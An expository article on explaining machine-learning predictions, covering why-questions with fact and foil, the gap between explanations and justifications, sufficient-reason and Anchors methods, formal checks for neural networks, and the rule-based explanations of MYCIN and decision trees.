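# Why-Questions in Explaining Machine-Learning Predictions

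## What a why-question about a prediction asks

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. Much of it deals with machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples rather than from a programmer. Such a program can be highly accurate even when its developers cannot readily tell a user why it gave a particular output. Researchers have developed two main ways to answer that question. One is to list the properties of the input that were enough for the output, and the other is to identify what separates that output from a different one the user expected. Choosing between them requires knowing what the user wanted, which the word "why" only partly specifies.

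### A classifier of arthropods

Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of what philosophers and psychologists have found out about explanation, works with a small imaginary example. A program sorts pictures of arthropods, the group of animals that includes insects and spiders, going by physical features such as the number of legs. It learned to do so from a large set of valid data, it is highly accurate, and entomologists use it on their research material. It also has an explanation function, called ExplAgent, which takes questions from the user. A table gives what Miller calls a simple lay model of the animals:

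| Type | Legs | Stinger | Eyes | Compound eyes | Wings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider | 8 | No | 8 | No | 0 |
| Beetle | 6 | No | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Bee | 6 | Yes | 5 | Yes | 4 |
| Fly | 6 | No | 5 | Yes | 2 |

Each column after the first is a *feature*, a property of an input. An *instance* is one particular input, with a value for every feature. For example, a typical spider is the instance with eight legs, no stinger, eight eyes, no compound eyes and no wings. The four types are *classes*. A *classifier* is a model that assigns an instance to one of a fixed set of classes. The class it assigns is its *prediction*, even when the class has nothing to do with the future. The *training set* is the set of examples the classifier learned from, each labelled with its correct class.

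There are many more possible instances than rows in the table. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) defines the space of instances as the product *D*₁ × *D*₂ × … × *D*ₗ, where each *D* is the set of values that one feature can take. The values that appear in the table give 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 72 instances, and the table describes four of them. The classifier must also assign a class to the other 68, such as a six-legged animal with eight eyes and a stinger. A *feature rule* is a statement of the form "if these features have these values, the model predicts this class". The rule "if the animal has eight legs, the model predicts Spider" fits the table, but it is true of the classifier only if it holds for all 36 eight-legged instances.

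In Miller's dialogue, a user asks ExplAgent why the program labelled image J a spider instead of a beetle. ExplAgent replies that the animal in the picture has eight legs, as spiders do, while beetles have six. When the user asks why it inferred eight legs instead of six, ExplAgent says it counted them and shows the image with the eight legs highlighted. The user then asks how it knows that spiders have eight legs, and it answers that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training set were labelled Spider. The user objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and asks why the program did not call image J an octopus. ExplAgent answers that its function is only to classify arthropods.

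In the user's opening question, the label Spider is the *fact*, the outcome that occurred. Beetle is the *foil*, the outcome that did not occur and that the user contrasts with the fact. Both terms come from the philosopher Peter Lipton, who wrote about contrastive explanation. He is easy to confuse with Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher who wrote about the disputed word "interpretable", especially because Miller cites both by surname alone.

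### The parts of a why-question

Miller follows the philosopher Sylvain Bromberger in describing a why-question as a whether-question, one whose correct answer is yes or no, with "why" in front of it. "Did the program label image J a spider?" becomes "Why did the program label image J a spider?" Anyone who asks the why-question presupposes that the answer to the whether-question is yes. The presupposition can be negative, as when a user asks why the program did *not* answer Octopus. It can also be false. If the program had labelled image J a bee, "Why a spider?" would have no correct answer, and the most helpful response would be to correct the user.

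The fact to be explained is called the *explanandum*, and whatever explains it is the *explanans*. Here the explanandum is that the program labelled image J a spider, and the explanans is that the animal has eight legs.

The philosopher van Fraassen (1980) argues in *Pragmatics of Explanation* that an explanation is an answer to a question, which is not the same thing as a proposition or an argument. He compares this to the way being a son is not the same as being a man, even if all sons are men and all men are sons. Likewise, "It has eight legs" only describes an animal until somebody asks a question that it answers. It explains why the program chose Spider over Beetle, but if the program also had a class for scorpions, which have eight legs too, it would not explain why the program chose Spider over Scorpion. Miller goes further than Bromberger and holds that every why-question has a foil,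 whether or not it is stated.

### Four requests behind one word

Even when a user states both fact and foil, it can be unclear what sort of answer would help. Miller cites the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who splits "why" into "how come?" and "what for?". Someone who asks why planets are spherical wants physics, because their shape serves no purpose, while someone who asks the same about ball bearings wants to know what purpose the designer had in mind. Users can ask both kinds of question about a classifier, because it is both a mechanism and somebody's product. For a model that learned from data, it helps to distinguish at least four requests: which inputs led to this output, how the program computed it, why the training data produced such a model, and whether the decision was right. The user in the dialogue moves from one to the next without saying so.

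Someone who asks "Why a spider instead of a beetle?" is asking for the inputs. Miller analyses the dialogue with Aristotle's four kinds of cause (matter, form, mechanism and purpose) and places this question at the level of form, because the answer compares the animal's shape with the shapes of two classes. The answer gives no information about how the program works, since "eight legs" would be equally correct for a neural network or a lookup table that sorted animals by their legs.

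When the user asks why the program inferred eight legs, the leg count from the previous answer becomes the thing to be explained. Miller places this question at the level of mechanism because the user wants to know where the classifier's input came from. ExplAgent's reply is rather thin because the highlighted picture lets the user check the count but doesn't show how the program tells a leg from an antenna.

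For Miller, the question "How do you know that spiders have eight legs?" concerns learning, because a separate algorithm, the one that trained the classifier, produced the link between legs and label. The question is no longer about image J, and it does not contain the word "why". ExplAgent's reply does not quite match it, because the user asked about spiders and the reply is about eight-legged animals. If half the spiders in the training set had lost a leg, almost all the eight-legged animals could still be spiders, but it would be false that almost all the spiders had eight legs. The classifier predicts the label from the legs, so ExplAgent's statistic is the right one for explaining the program but a poor one for describing spiders.

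The octopus question has a foil that the classifier could never have produced. All the classifier's classes are arthropods, so no change to the animal in the picture would have led to the label Octopus, and comparing spiders with octopuses would only have misled the user. Miller reads the question as one about the program's purpose, and ExplAgent answers it that way. But the user is also questioning whether the decision was right, objecting that eight legs are not enough to make something a spider. The reply meets that objection only if every picture the entomologists submit shows an arthropod.

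The classifier alone does not contain the information needed for all these answers, so Miller proposes a second model used only for explanation. It would record when the program detected each property and assigned each category, and a further part would cover the learning. Miller accepts that this second model may only approximate the classifier, so someone has to check whether its answers are true of the classifier.

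### Explanation and justification

A user who doubts that a decision was right wants a *justification*. Miller adopts the definition from Biran and Cotton's *Explanation and justification in machine learning* (2017), in which a justification explains why a decision is good but need not describe how the system reached it. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) likewise distinguishes justifications, which are good reasons for a decision, from explanations, which are the actual reasons. *Explaining Explanations* (2018), an overview of research on interpretability, separates "why" from "why-should" questions.

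The actual reasons for a prediction may or may not be good ones. If the arthropod program labelled a photograph of a scorpion Spider because of its legs, "it has eight legs" would correctly explain a wrong label. If the program recognised a real spider by the web in the background, an entomologist could still justify the label by pointing to the legs, but that would give the user a false idea of how the program works.

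Many early expert systems, programs that ran on rules taken from human specialists, explained their decisions by putting those rules into words. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the literature, this proved inadequate, and developers turned to what they called justifications, or arguments for why the system made a particular decision. Researchers argued that justifications led to better adoption. The review warns that the distinction between the two approaches is not always clear, and that relying too much on justification can turn into persuasion.

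Researchers disagree about how much persuasion is acceptable. Miller allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better if the aim is to get people to act in some positive way. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* rejects this approach and argues that explanations should give people grounds to decide whether to trust a model, not push them into trusting it. The stricter view is safer for someone who has to decide whether to rely on a prediction, because a persuasive story can raise trust in bad predictions as easily as in good ones.

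The distinction is hard to ignore with large language models, since anyone can ask one why it gave an answer. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) explains that the model produces its reply as it does all its text, by predicting the next fragment, with "why?" now added to what came before. The reply is a justification at the level of content, giving reasons that would, if true, make the answer make sense, rather than a trace of the model's internal activations. The paper defends this as a proper kind of explanation because people can't observe the workings of their own brains either. That may be so, but a reason can make an answer sensible without having played any part in producing it, so a user who wanted to know which inputs mattered still doesn't know.

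*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) treats justification as a larger matter that concerns the use of a model as a whole, for everyone it might be applied to. Epistemic justification is about whether the model's outputs are reliable. Moral justification is about such things as fairness, legitimacy and people's well-being, and an unreliable model will almost inevitably lack it too. Checking reliability takes statistical and computational training, so the paper assigns the task to developers and the authorities that use the model, not to the people affected by the decisions. A loan applicant who complains that a refusal was not right could therefore mean that the bank got this one case wrong, or that no bank should be using the model at all.

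### One prediction, the whole model and the world

Explanations differ in scale in the same way. Ignatiev and colleagues call an explanation *local* if it is about one instance and *global* if it does not depend on any particular instance. "Why did the program label image J a spider?" calls for a local answer, while "What does the program base its labels on?" calls for a global one. Most of the methods that Ignatiev and colleagues survey are local, with exceptions such as methods that distil a neural network into a simpler model. Miller also concentrates on particular facts, arguing that users lose trust when they cannot make sense of the behaviour they see. However, users learn little about the model as a whole from local answers. A user who learns that the program labelled image J a spider because of its legs still does not know how the program distinguishes a fly from a beetle, since both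 have six legs and differ in Miller's table only in the number of eyes.

A model's reasons also differ from causes in the world. The classifier labels an animal Spider because it has eight legs, but having eight legs does not make an animal a spider. If anything, the animal has eight legs because it is a spider. A reason can even be true of the program and false of the animal. Miller's table lists two wings for beetles, but most living beetles have four, with the front pair hardened into a cover. If a program had learned from such descriptions, "because it has two wings" might correctly explain why it answered Beetle.

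A question's wording does not reliably show which of these the asker means. Karimi (2026), in *Position*, sorts questions by whether they concern the data, the model or a single decision. Karimi classifies "Why are most successful applicants male?" as a question about the data because it concerns biases in the world the data came from, even though it sounds like a request to explain decisions. "How can I change my loan rejection?" is about a single decision, though it does not contain the word "why".

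Karimi argues that all such questions call for a causal model, a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others, and offers a proof that the true causal model is sufficient to answer them. The proof depends heavily on its definitions, since Karimi counts an answer as accurate and complete only when it matches what the true causal model predicts. Karimi's distinction between a causal model of the world and the predictor itself is more useful here, because the predictor is much easier to access. If an applicant asks whether a higher income would have changed the prediction, the bank can change that one number and run the program again. Rerunning the program can't show whether the applicant would then have repaid the loan, because that is a question about the world.

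## Feature rules as answers: which features are enough for a prediction

A feature rule covers every input that shares certain feature values, whereas a bank that changes an applicant's income and runs its program again learns about only one altered input. Suppose the arthropod program labels a picture Fly and a user asks why. "Because the animal has five eyes and no stinger" answers the question if the program labels every such animal Fly, whatever its other features are.

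A true rule can still be a poor answer. If the explanation listed all five of the fly's features, the rule would be true automatically, since only one instance has all five values, but the user couldn't tell which features mattered. Computer scientists have therefore defined a kind of rule with no unnecessary conditions.

### Sufficient reasons

*From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) sets out the definition in two conditions. Let *f* be the classifier, *x* the instance and *S* a set of its features. *S* is a *sufficient reason* for the prediction *f*(*x*) if

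(a) *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every possible input *x*′ that has the same values as *x* on all the features in *S*, and

(b) no smaller set contained in *S* meets condition (a).

Some authors call any set that meets condition (a) a "sufficient reason", and call it minimal if it also meets (b). Others prefer the name *abductive explanation* (AXp). A third name, *prime-implicant explanation*, comes from logic. Ignatiev and colleagues explain that an implicant is a set of conditions that together imply a statement, and a prime implicant is one that contains no smaller implicant.

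If the four rows of Miller's table are the only possible inputs, the fly has two sufficient reasons, {five eyes, no stinger} and {five eyes, two wings}. The fly has six legs, no stinger, five eyes, compound eyes and two wings. The beetle differs from it only in the number of eyes, so any set that leaves out the eyes fits the beetle too. Five eyes rule out the beetle and the spider, but the bee also has five. The bee differs from the fly in having a stinger and four wings, so adding either "no stinger" or "two wings" excludes it. Both values in each set are therefore needed. Six legs and compound eyes appear in neither set because they exclude only the spider, which the number of eyes already excludes.

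### Finding a sufficient reason by deletion

A simple procedure finds one sufficient reason for any classifier, provided there is some way to check condition (a). Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, describe a version of it. It starts with all the instance's values fixed, which is always sufficient, and then frees one feature at a time, letting it take any value. If every input that still matches gets the original prediction, the feature stays free. If another class becomes possible, the procedure restores the feature. For the fly, taking the features in the order of the table's columns, it runs as follows:

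| Feature freed | Values still fixed | Animals that match | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs | No stinger, five eyes, compound eyes, two wings | Fly | Stays free |
| Stinger | Five eyes, compound eyes, two wings | Fly | Stays free |
| Eyes | Compound eyes, two wings | Beetle, fly | Restored |
| Compound eyes | Five eyes, two wings | Fly | Stays free |
| Wings | Five eyes | Bee, fly | Restored |

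The result is {five eyes, two wings}. Working through the columns from right to left would free the wings before the stinger and give {five eyes, no stinger} instead.

One pass through the features is enough, because freeing more features can only enlarge the set of matching inputs, so a feature that had to be restored early would fail again later. However, features that pass separate checks cannot always be freed together. With the fly's other values fixed, either the stinger or the wings can vary without changing the prediction, but if both vary, the bee matches the remaining values.

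A person can check four animals by eye, but checking a real classifier means searching a vast range of inputs for a counterexample, so researchers use automated solvers. Ignatiev and colleagues translate the classifier into logical formulas and add a formula stating that its prediction differs from the one it made. The instance's values contradict these formulas because the classifier made that prediction for them. Any minimal subset of the values that still produces a contradiction is a sufficient reason.

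### Which inputs count as possible

The fly's two reasons are sufficient only if the four animals in Miller's table are the only possible ones. One classifier that labels all four correctly assigns Spider to anything with eight legs. Among the rest, it assigns Bee if there is a stinger, Fly if there is no stinger and there are five eyes, and Beetle otherwise. If all 72 combinations of feature values are possible, neither of the fly's reasons is sufficient for this classifier. Twelve combinations have five eyes and no stinger, but six of those have eight legs and are labeled Spider. Eight combinations have five eyes and two wings, but only two of those are labeled Fly. The only sufficient reason for Fly is then {six legs, five eyes, no stinger}.

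Widening the range of possible inputs can make a sufficient set of features insufficient, but never the reverse, so guaranteed rules tend to get longer as the range widens. The full range includes animals that nobody will ever photograph, and a rule may need extra conditions just to exclude them. A narrow range gives short rules, but they may rest on coincidences among the animals in it. Users need to know the range to tell what a rule guarantees.

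### When there are several answers

A set of features may not be the smallest one that guarantees a prediction, even if no feature can be dropped from it. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which fixing the second and third features of an input guarantees its class. Neither does so alone, so the pair is a sufficient reason, but the first feature is also enough by itself. Computer scientists call the pair *minimal* and the single feature *minimum*. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) draws the same distinction for neural additive models, using the terms *subset-minimal* and *cardinally minimal*.

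The order in which the deletion procedure frees the features determines which minimal set it finds. Finding a minimum set, one with the fewest possible features, is much harder, even for decision trees, as Arenas and colleagues point out. The two fly reasons are equally short, so we couldn't choose between them by size anyway.

Users can partly control which features remain in the explanation by choosing the order of deletion. An entomologist working from photographs in which stingers are hard to see would be better off with the wing count, and can get it by having the procedure try deleting the stinger first. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021), which covers text classifiers, lets the user assign a cost to each word and looks for the lowest-cost set of words that guarantees the prediction. A good order is harder to choose for large inputs. Boumazouza and colleagues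 object that choosing one requires knowing which features matter, which is what the explanation was supposed to reveal.

The other option is to list all the sufficient reasons, and Ignatiev and colleagues devised what they describe as the first algorithm for this. The full list contains information that a single reason lacks. A user who saw only {five eyes, two wings} might conclude that the fly needed its two wings to get the label, when five eyes and no stinger would also have been enough. Both reasons include the five eyes, which are therefore indispensable. Showing both seems sensible, but if there were hundreds of reasons, it would be better to start with the features common to all of them, although there may be none. The spider in Miller's table, for example, has four sufficient reasons, each a single value (eight legs, eight eyes, no compound eyes, no wings), so they have nothing in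 common.

### Feature rules and Hempel's model

Philosophers of science had a theory of explanation with much the same structure decades before anyone applied it to classifiers. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, argued that explaining an event means deducing it from general laws and statements of particular conditions. Their first example is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops briefly before it rises, because the glass tube warms and expands first, leaving more room inside. The particular conditions are that the thermometer is made of glass and mercury and is in hot water. The laws describe how glass and mercury expand and how slowly glass conducts heat.

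In the fly example, the feature rule serves as the law, the condition is that this animal has five eyes and no stinger, and the label follows by deduction. Hempel and Oppenheim also required the premises to be testable and true, and a feature rule can be both. Anyone with access to the program can try more inputs, and one five-eyed, stingless animal with a different label would refute the rule. Hempel and Oppenheim also held that an adequate explanation could have predicted the event beforehand. Someone who knows the rule for flies can predict the label of the next five-eyed, stingless animal.

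Whether a feature rule counts as a law is less clear. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes Hempel's contrast between laws and accidental truths. Even if every member of the Greensbury School Board in 1964 was bald, membership does not explain why any of them was bald. A feature rule that holds only among four animals seems similarly accidental. A rule that holds for all 72 combinations is more like a law because it also implies what the program would answer for animals it has not been given, though it holds only until someone retrains the program.

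Critics of Hempel's model produced deductions that meet its conditions but explain nothing. In a well-known example from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, a man regularly takes birth-control pills. No man who does so becomes pregnant, so it follows that he will not. Hempel and Oppenheim required the deduction to need its laws, but not every condition mentioned in those laws. Condition (b) deals with this objection. Being a man is enough for the conclusion, so the explanation leaves out the pills, just as the explanation of the fly leaves out its six legs when only four animals are possible.

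Another objection is that even a minimal deduction can pick out something that did not cause the event. Given a law that storms follow sharp falls in the barometer, a forecaster can deduce a storm from the reading, using only premises the deduction needs. But the barometer does not cause the storm; falling air pressure causes both the storm and the low reading. Hempel and Oppenheim had little room to distinguish causes from mere signs, because they took conditions to cause an event jointly if, by law, such events always follow such conditions.

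The classifier described above checks legs, then the stinger, then eyes, and never checks the wings. Yet if the four animals are the only possible inputs, {five eyes, two wings} is a sufficient reason for its answer. Among those animals, any with five eyes and two wings has no stinger, so the wing count, like the barometer reading, helps predict the outcome without causing it. A user who took the explanation as a description of how the program works would wrongly believe that it checks the wings.

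Counting all combinations as possible removes this mistake. If a program ignores a feature, letting that feature vary never changes a prediction, so the deletion procedure always frees it. Even so, changing a feature in a sufficient reason may not change the prediction. Suppose a program labels anything with a stinger or four wings as Bee. A bee has both, so each is a sufficient reason by itself, but taking away the stinger would not change the label. Someone who wants to know which changes would alter the prediction needs a CXp instead.

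### Anchors: rules that usually hold

Guaranteed rules are often too long to be very useful. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, cite psychological studies reporting that people can keep about seven separate items in short-term memory but can handle only four or five that interact. They imagine a loan approval whose guaranteed explanation has six conditions, including ones on income, debt, citizenship and length of employment. If 98% of the applicants who met the two conditions on income and debt got the same decision, most people would probably prefer an explanation with only those two.

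Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, made this trade in a method that works on any classifier, because it only needs to run the model and look at the output. It begins with a way of generating altered versions of the input. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", which a model had judged positive, the method swaps some of the words for others of the same part of speech. It then looks for a rule, called an *anchor*, that the original input satisfies and that nearly always keeps the prediction the same. Two quantities describe a rule *A*:

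- *Precision* is the probability that an altered input *z* gets the same prediction as the original, given that *z* satisfies *A*.
- *Coverage* is the probability that an altered input satisfies *A* in the first place.

Ribeiro and colleagues required a precision of at least 0.95 and preferred the rule with the highest coverage among those that reached it. For the film review, the anchor was the presence of "not" and "bad".

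The search starts with an empty rule, which every input satisfies, and adds conditions one at a time rather than deleting them. It can't compute each candidate's precision exactly, so it estimates precision from samples, drawing most of them for candidates that are hard to tell apart. It keeps the ten best candidates at each step so that one unlucky choice does not spoil the result. Explanations took a few seconds to a few minutes to generate. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search by reusing rules it has already found.

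Precision and coverage both depend on how the altered inputs are generated. If all 72 combinations are equally likely, the rule "five eyes and no stinger" has a precision of 1/2 and a coverage of 1/6 for the three-step arthropod classifier. Adding "six legs" raises the precision to 1 and halves the coverage. But if the program receives only the four animals in Miller's table, in equal numbers, the shorter rule has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 1/4. A precision figure therefore means little unless the user knows which inputs it refers to. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that realistic alterations are hard to generate in some domains. For photographs, they pasted parts of one picture onto another, and a network still predicted "beagle" with over 90% confidence for what they call "admittedly bizarre" images.

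They also tested whether anchors help people predict what a model will do. The 26 participants, all students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course, saw some predictions with explanations and then guessed the model's output for new cases, or answered "I don't know". The explanations were either anchors or came from LIME, an earlier method by the same researchers that gives each feature a positive or negative weight. One model predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. After one anchor, participants were right in 100% of the cases they attempted, compared with 68% after one LIME explanation, and they took 13 seconds per prediction instead of 28.5. But they attempted only 43% of cases, compared with 89% with LIME. After two explanations, accuracy was 90% with LIME and 87% with anchors. For a model that predicted rearrest after prison, accuracy was about 98%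 with both methods after one explanation, and 96% with anchors and 73% with LIME after two.

The most consistent benefit was that people with anchors knew better when not to make a prediction. They can check whether an input satisfies a rule, but they can't tell from a list of weights which other inputs the weights apply to. However, in tests with simulated users, a single anchor for the rearrest models covered only 1% to 7% of new cases on average. An anchor can also become very long near a model's decision boundary. One income prediction needed nine of the person's twelve features, which reveals little except that the case was near the boundary.

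### Probabilistic sufficient reasons

Later researchers built the same relaxation into the formal definition. For Arenas and colleagues, a set of features is a *δ-sufficient reason* if at least a fraction *δ* of the inputs that share its values get the same prediction. When *δ* = 1, this is condition (a). *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) generalises the definition by drawing the remaining features from any distribution, so that likely inputs can count for more. Koriche and colleagues also consider the reverse problem, fixing the number of conditions at what a person can take in and looking for the set with the lowest error.

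The deletion procedure can fail under this relaxation. Arenas and colleagues give an example with three features, each either 0 or 1. The model outputs yes for 111 and for the four inputs with at most one 1, and no for the three inputs with exactly two 1s. Suppose *δ* is 5/8 and we want to explain the output for 111. Fixing all three values gives a probability of 1, which is above the threshold. Freeing any one of them gives 1/2, because one of the two matching inputs gets a no. This is below the threshold, so the procedure stops with all three values fixed. Freeing all three gives 5/8, because five of the eight possible inputs get a yes, so the empty set meets the threshold, but the procedure never reaches it.

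Two guaranteed rules for different classes can never apply to the same input if they cover the same range, because that input would have to get both predictions. Anchors lack this guarantee, so two of them can conflict, as Ribeiro and colleagues admit, though they consider it unlikely. An applicant who meets both conditions in the loan example may still be among the 2% whom the bank refuses.

Hempel faced a similar choice, and allowed that a statistical law could explain a patient's recovery from a streptococcal infection if it made recovery highly probable after penicillin. Miller concludes from the research on human explanation that people find such statistical generalisations unsatisfying unless they also get a causal explanation of the generalisation. People given a figure of 98% may ask what happened to the other 2%. The shorter rule is usually better for understanding a model quickly,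 but someone relying on a single high-stakes prediction may reasonably want the longer one.

Koriche and colleagues extend feature rules by attaching weights to the features. In one of their examples, a lender sets an interest rate of 8%. An ordinary feature rule could include the applicant's low debt and short credit history without showing that the first lowers the rate and the second raises it. The weighted version attributes −3 percentage points to the low debt and +11 to the short history, which add up to the rate. This is clearly better for numerical predictions, but it loses some of the simplicity that made rules attractive.

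### Guaranteed reasons for neural networks

For small models, solvers can directly prove that a set of features is enough to guarantee the prediction. This is much harder for large neural networks, because each check in the deletion procedure requires a difficult search and an image may have thousands of features. Recent methods usually begin by letting the features outside the explanation vary only slightly from their original values, instead of letting them take any value.

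*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) replaces the network with a smaller one. The method merges neurons that behave alike and keeps track of the possible error, so the small network outputs a range for each class instead of a single score. If the lowest possible score for the predicted class is above the highest for every other class, the features are enough for the small network, and Bassan and colleagues prove that they are also enough for the original. If the ranges overlap, the check is inconclusive, and the method looks for a counterexample and tries it on the original network. If the counterexample changes the original network's prediction, the feature being tested has to stay in the explanation. Otherwise, the method splits some of the merged neurons and tries again.

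Their toy example has three features and two classes. In the original network, the third feature alone is enough to guarantee class 2. When they merge all three hidden neurons in a layer, however, the possible scores run from 4 to 28 for class 1 and from 17 to 59 for class 2. These ranges overlap, so they don't prove the guarantee. When they merge only two neurons, the ranges shrink to 8–22 and 37–55, so class 2 always scores higher and the guarantee is proved.

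On three standard image collections (handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs), the method cut computing time by 41%, 36% and 56% compared with running the deletion procedure on the full network. It still took about two minutes per digit and almost three hours per traffic sign, while Anchors took less than a second for either. But the sets of pixels that Anchors found were sufficient for only 25% of the digits, 17% of the traffic signs and 3% of the photographs. The comparison is a little unfair to Anchors, which is not designed to guarantee sufficiency, but it shows that a high-precision rule can still have exceptions. *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* shows how to combine the two approaches for text, by adding the fewest words that turn an anchor into a guaranteed rule.

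Boumazouza and colleagues' method, FAME, frees pixels in groups rather than one by one. Checking each pixel separately can't justify freeing many together, for the same reason that the fly's stinger and wings could not both vary. FAME calculates a limit on how much a whole group could shift the scores in the worst case, and frees the group if that limit is too small to change the class. For one traffic-sign network, it produced explanations of 322 pixels on average in 7.4 seconds, compared with 338 pixels in 185 seconds for VERIX+, the leading earlier tool. On another of the four networks tested, FAME's explanations were larger than those of VERIX+. FAME also produced the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image network, but it did not prove that every pixel in them is necessary.

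The guarantees in these tests cover only small changes to the other features, although the phrase "whatever the other features are" suggests any change. Boumazouza and colleagues let the remaining pixels vary by at most 0.05 for digits and 0.01 for traffic signs, so the explanation does not cover a picture that looks noticeably different. A set of 322 pixels is also too large a rule for anyone to hold in mind, although a person may be able to see it as a highlighted area of the picture.

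Solvers are further from handling language models. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) applies them to transformers, the type of network on which large language models are built. It deals with *circuits*, small parts of a network that carry out a particular task, and checks, for example, whether a circuit makes the same decisions as a simple reference program over a stated range of inputs. It explicitly does not aim to verify arbitrary language models end to end.

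## Reading the rule off a decision tree or an expert system

Some programs, unlike neural networks, consist entirely of rules. Such a program can display the rule it used, so nobody needs a solver to work out a reason afterwards. Developers of expert systems took this approach in the 1970s, and many researchers consider decision trees easy to understand for much the same reason. But a displayed rule can be accurate and still leave out what the user wanted to know, or include conditions that the answer didn't need.

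### MYCIN's WHY command

MYCIN was an expert system that advised physicians on diagnosing and treating infectious diseases. It worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying an organism. It looked for rules that could help reach that goal, then tried to determine whether their conditions held by applying other rules or asking the physician. Each conclusion in a rule had a *certainty factor*, a number indicating how strongly the rule's conditions supported it.

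The explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history of this work by members of the project, Edward Shortliffe added a command called RULE that showed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team realised that an English version would help physicians too. Randall Davis then renamed the command WHY and let users follow the reasoning through several steps.

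*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces part of a consultation in which MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital and the user types WHY. MYCIN first restates the question as why it is important to determine this. It then answers that the information will help to determine the organism's category, and displays Rule 037. Three of the rule's conditions are already established: the organism is gram-negative (the result of a staining test), rod-shaped and facultative (able to grow with or without oxygen). If the patient also did not catch the infection in hospital, there is "strongly suggestive evidence", with a certainty factor of 0.8, that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae.

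When the user types WHY again, MYCIN replies that the category is needed to identify the organism, and displays the rule that connects the two. The command HOW works in the other direction, showing how MYCIN established a fact. If the user types "HOW 1.3", MYCIN cites Rule 027 as its basis for concluding that the organism was facultative. For "HOW 1.1", which concerns the staining test, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the user had answered.

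WHY therefore meant "Why do you want this information?", not "Why did you reach this conclusion?" Users could ask the second question in typed English. When one asked how MYCIN had identified an organism as *E. coli*, it listed three rules, which had raised the certainty to 0.47, 0.55 and finally 0.74, along with an earlier answer from the user. None of these rules guaranteed the conclusion. MYCIN also assigned a certainty of 0.7 to the same organism being *Bacteroides*. *E. coli* came first partly because the evidence for *Bacteroides* was slightly weaker, but the list of rules did not show this.

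### Why the rule holds

Scott and colleagues thought that printing a rule could be enough of an explanation if the rule adequately showed why the program had acted. Clancey, in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, describes how this failed when he used MYCIN's rules in GUIDON, a program for teaching medical students. His best-known example is the rule "If the patient is less than 8 years old, don't prescribe tetracycline." The rule does not mention that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently discolours the teeth. Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls that when he was new to the project, he understood every word of the rule but not why it was correct.

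MYCIN could display a rule, which is a law in Hempel's terms, but not the reasoning that justified it. The experts had left out the steps in that reasoning because they are the same for every patient. Clancey found that physicians often could not justify rules they believed and followed, so even the people who had supplied the rules could not always provide the missing steps.

It is also hard to say how much a justification should include. Clancey points out that a full account of the tetracycline rule would soon get into the theory of chemical bonds. Most people are satisfied once they hear that the drug blackens teeth, because they already know why that is undesirable. A justification can also be useful without being true. Medical students learned to remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis by imagining the bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have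 since discredited that account, but it still works as a memory aid.

Some rules need very little justification. "If the patient is male, then the patient is not pregnant" rests on common knowledge, and other rules rest on definitions or on the identifying properties of an organism. For rules based on causes, Clancey describes a program that related MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to the usual stages of an infection. Its explanation for the link between alcoholism and *Diplococcus* meningitis was that alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible to infection. This explanation is much closer to what a student needs, although someone had to supply the medical knowledge separately.

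MYCIN also couldn't explain the order of its questions. It might ask about alcoholism before steroids only because one rule had a lower number than the other, and the rules were numbered in the order people entered them. Citing the rule numbers would truthfully answer "Why did you ask this first?", but it wouldn't teach a student anything about diagnosis.

*Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* reports that the team later found that some simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew and what had come up earlier. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) responded with a prototype that adjusted its explanations to the user's expertise. Clancey came to doubt that a rule has one objective justification. In his 1993 notes, he argues that people can give any number of reasons for or against a rule, and that developers should instead record what was wrong with the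 previous version. This is good advice for people maintaining rules, but a physician deciding whether to give a child tetracycline still needs to know that the drug can stain developing teeth.

Besides the missing reasons, Clancey found conditions that added little or nothing to a rule's medical content. One rule requires the patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic, but the age condition is there only because MYCIN's developers assumed that children are not alcoholics. Another requires the patient to have had both surgery and neurosurgery, although the second implies the first. Clancey's explanation program removed these *screening clauses*, along with conditions that merely described the context, which left only one condition in the vast majority of rules. Decision trees accumulate unnecessary conditions in a similar way, and researchers have measured how many.

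### The path through a decision tree

A *decision tree* classifies an input by checking one feature at a time. The first check is at the *root*, and each result determines the next check, until the input reaches a *leaf*, which gives the class. The usual explanation of a prediction is the *path* from root to leaf, read as a feature rule. The path guarantees the prediction, because any input that gets the same results on those checks reaches the same leaf.

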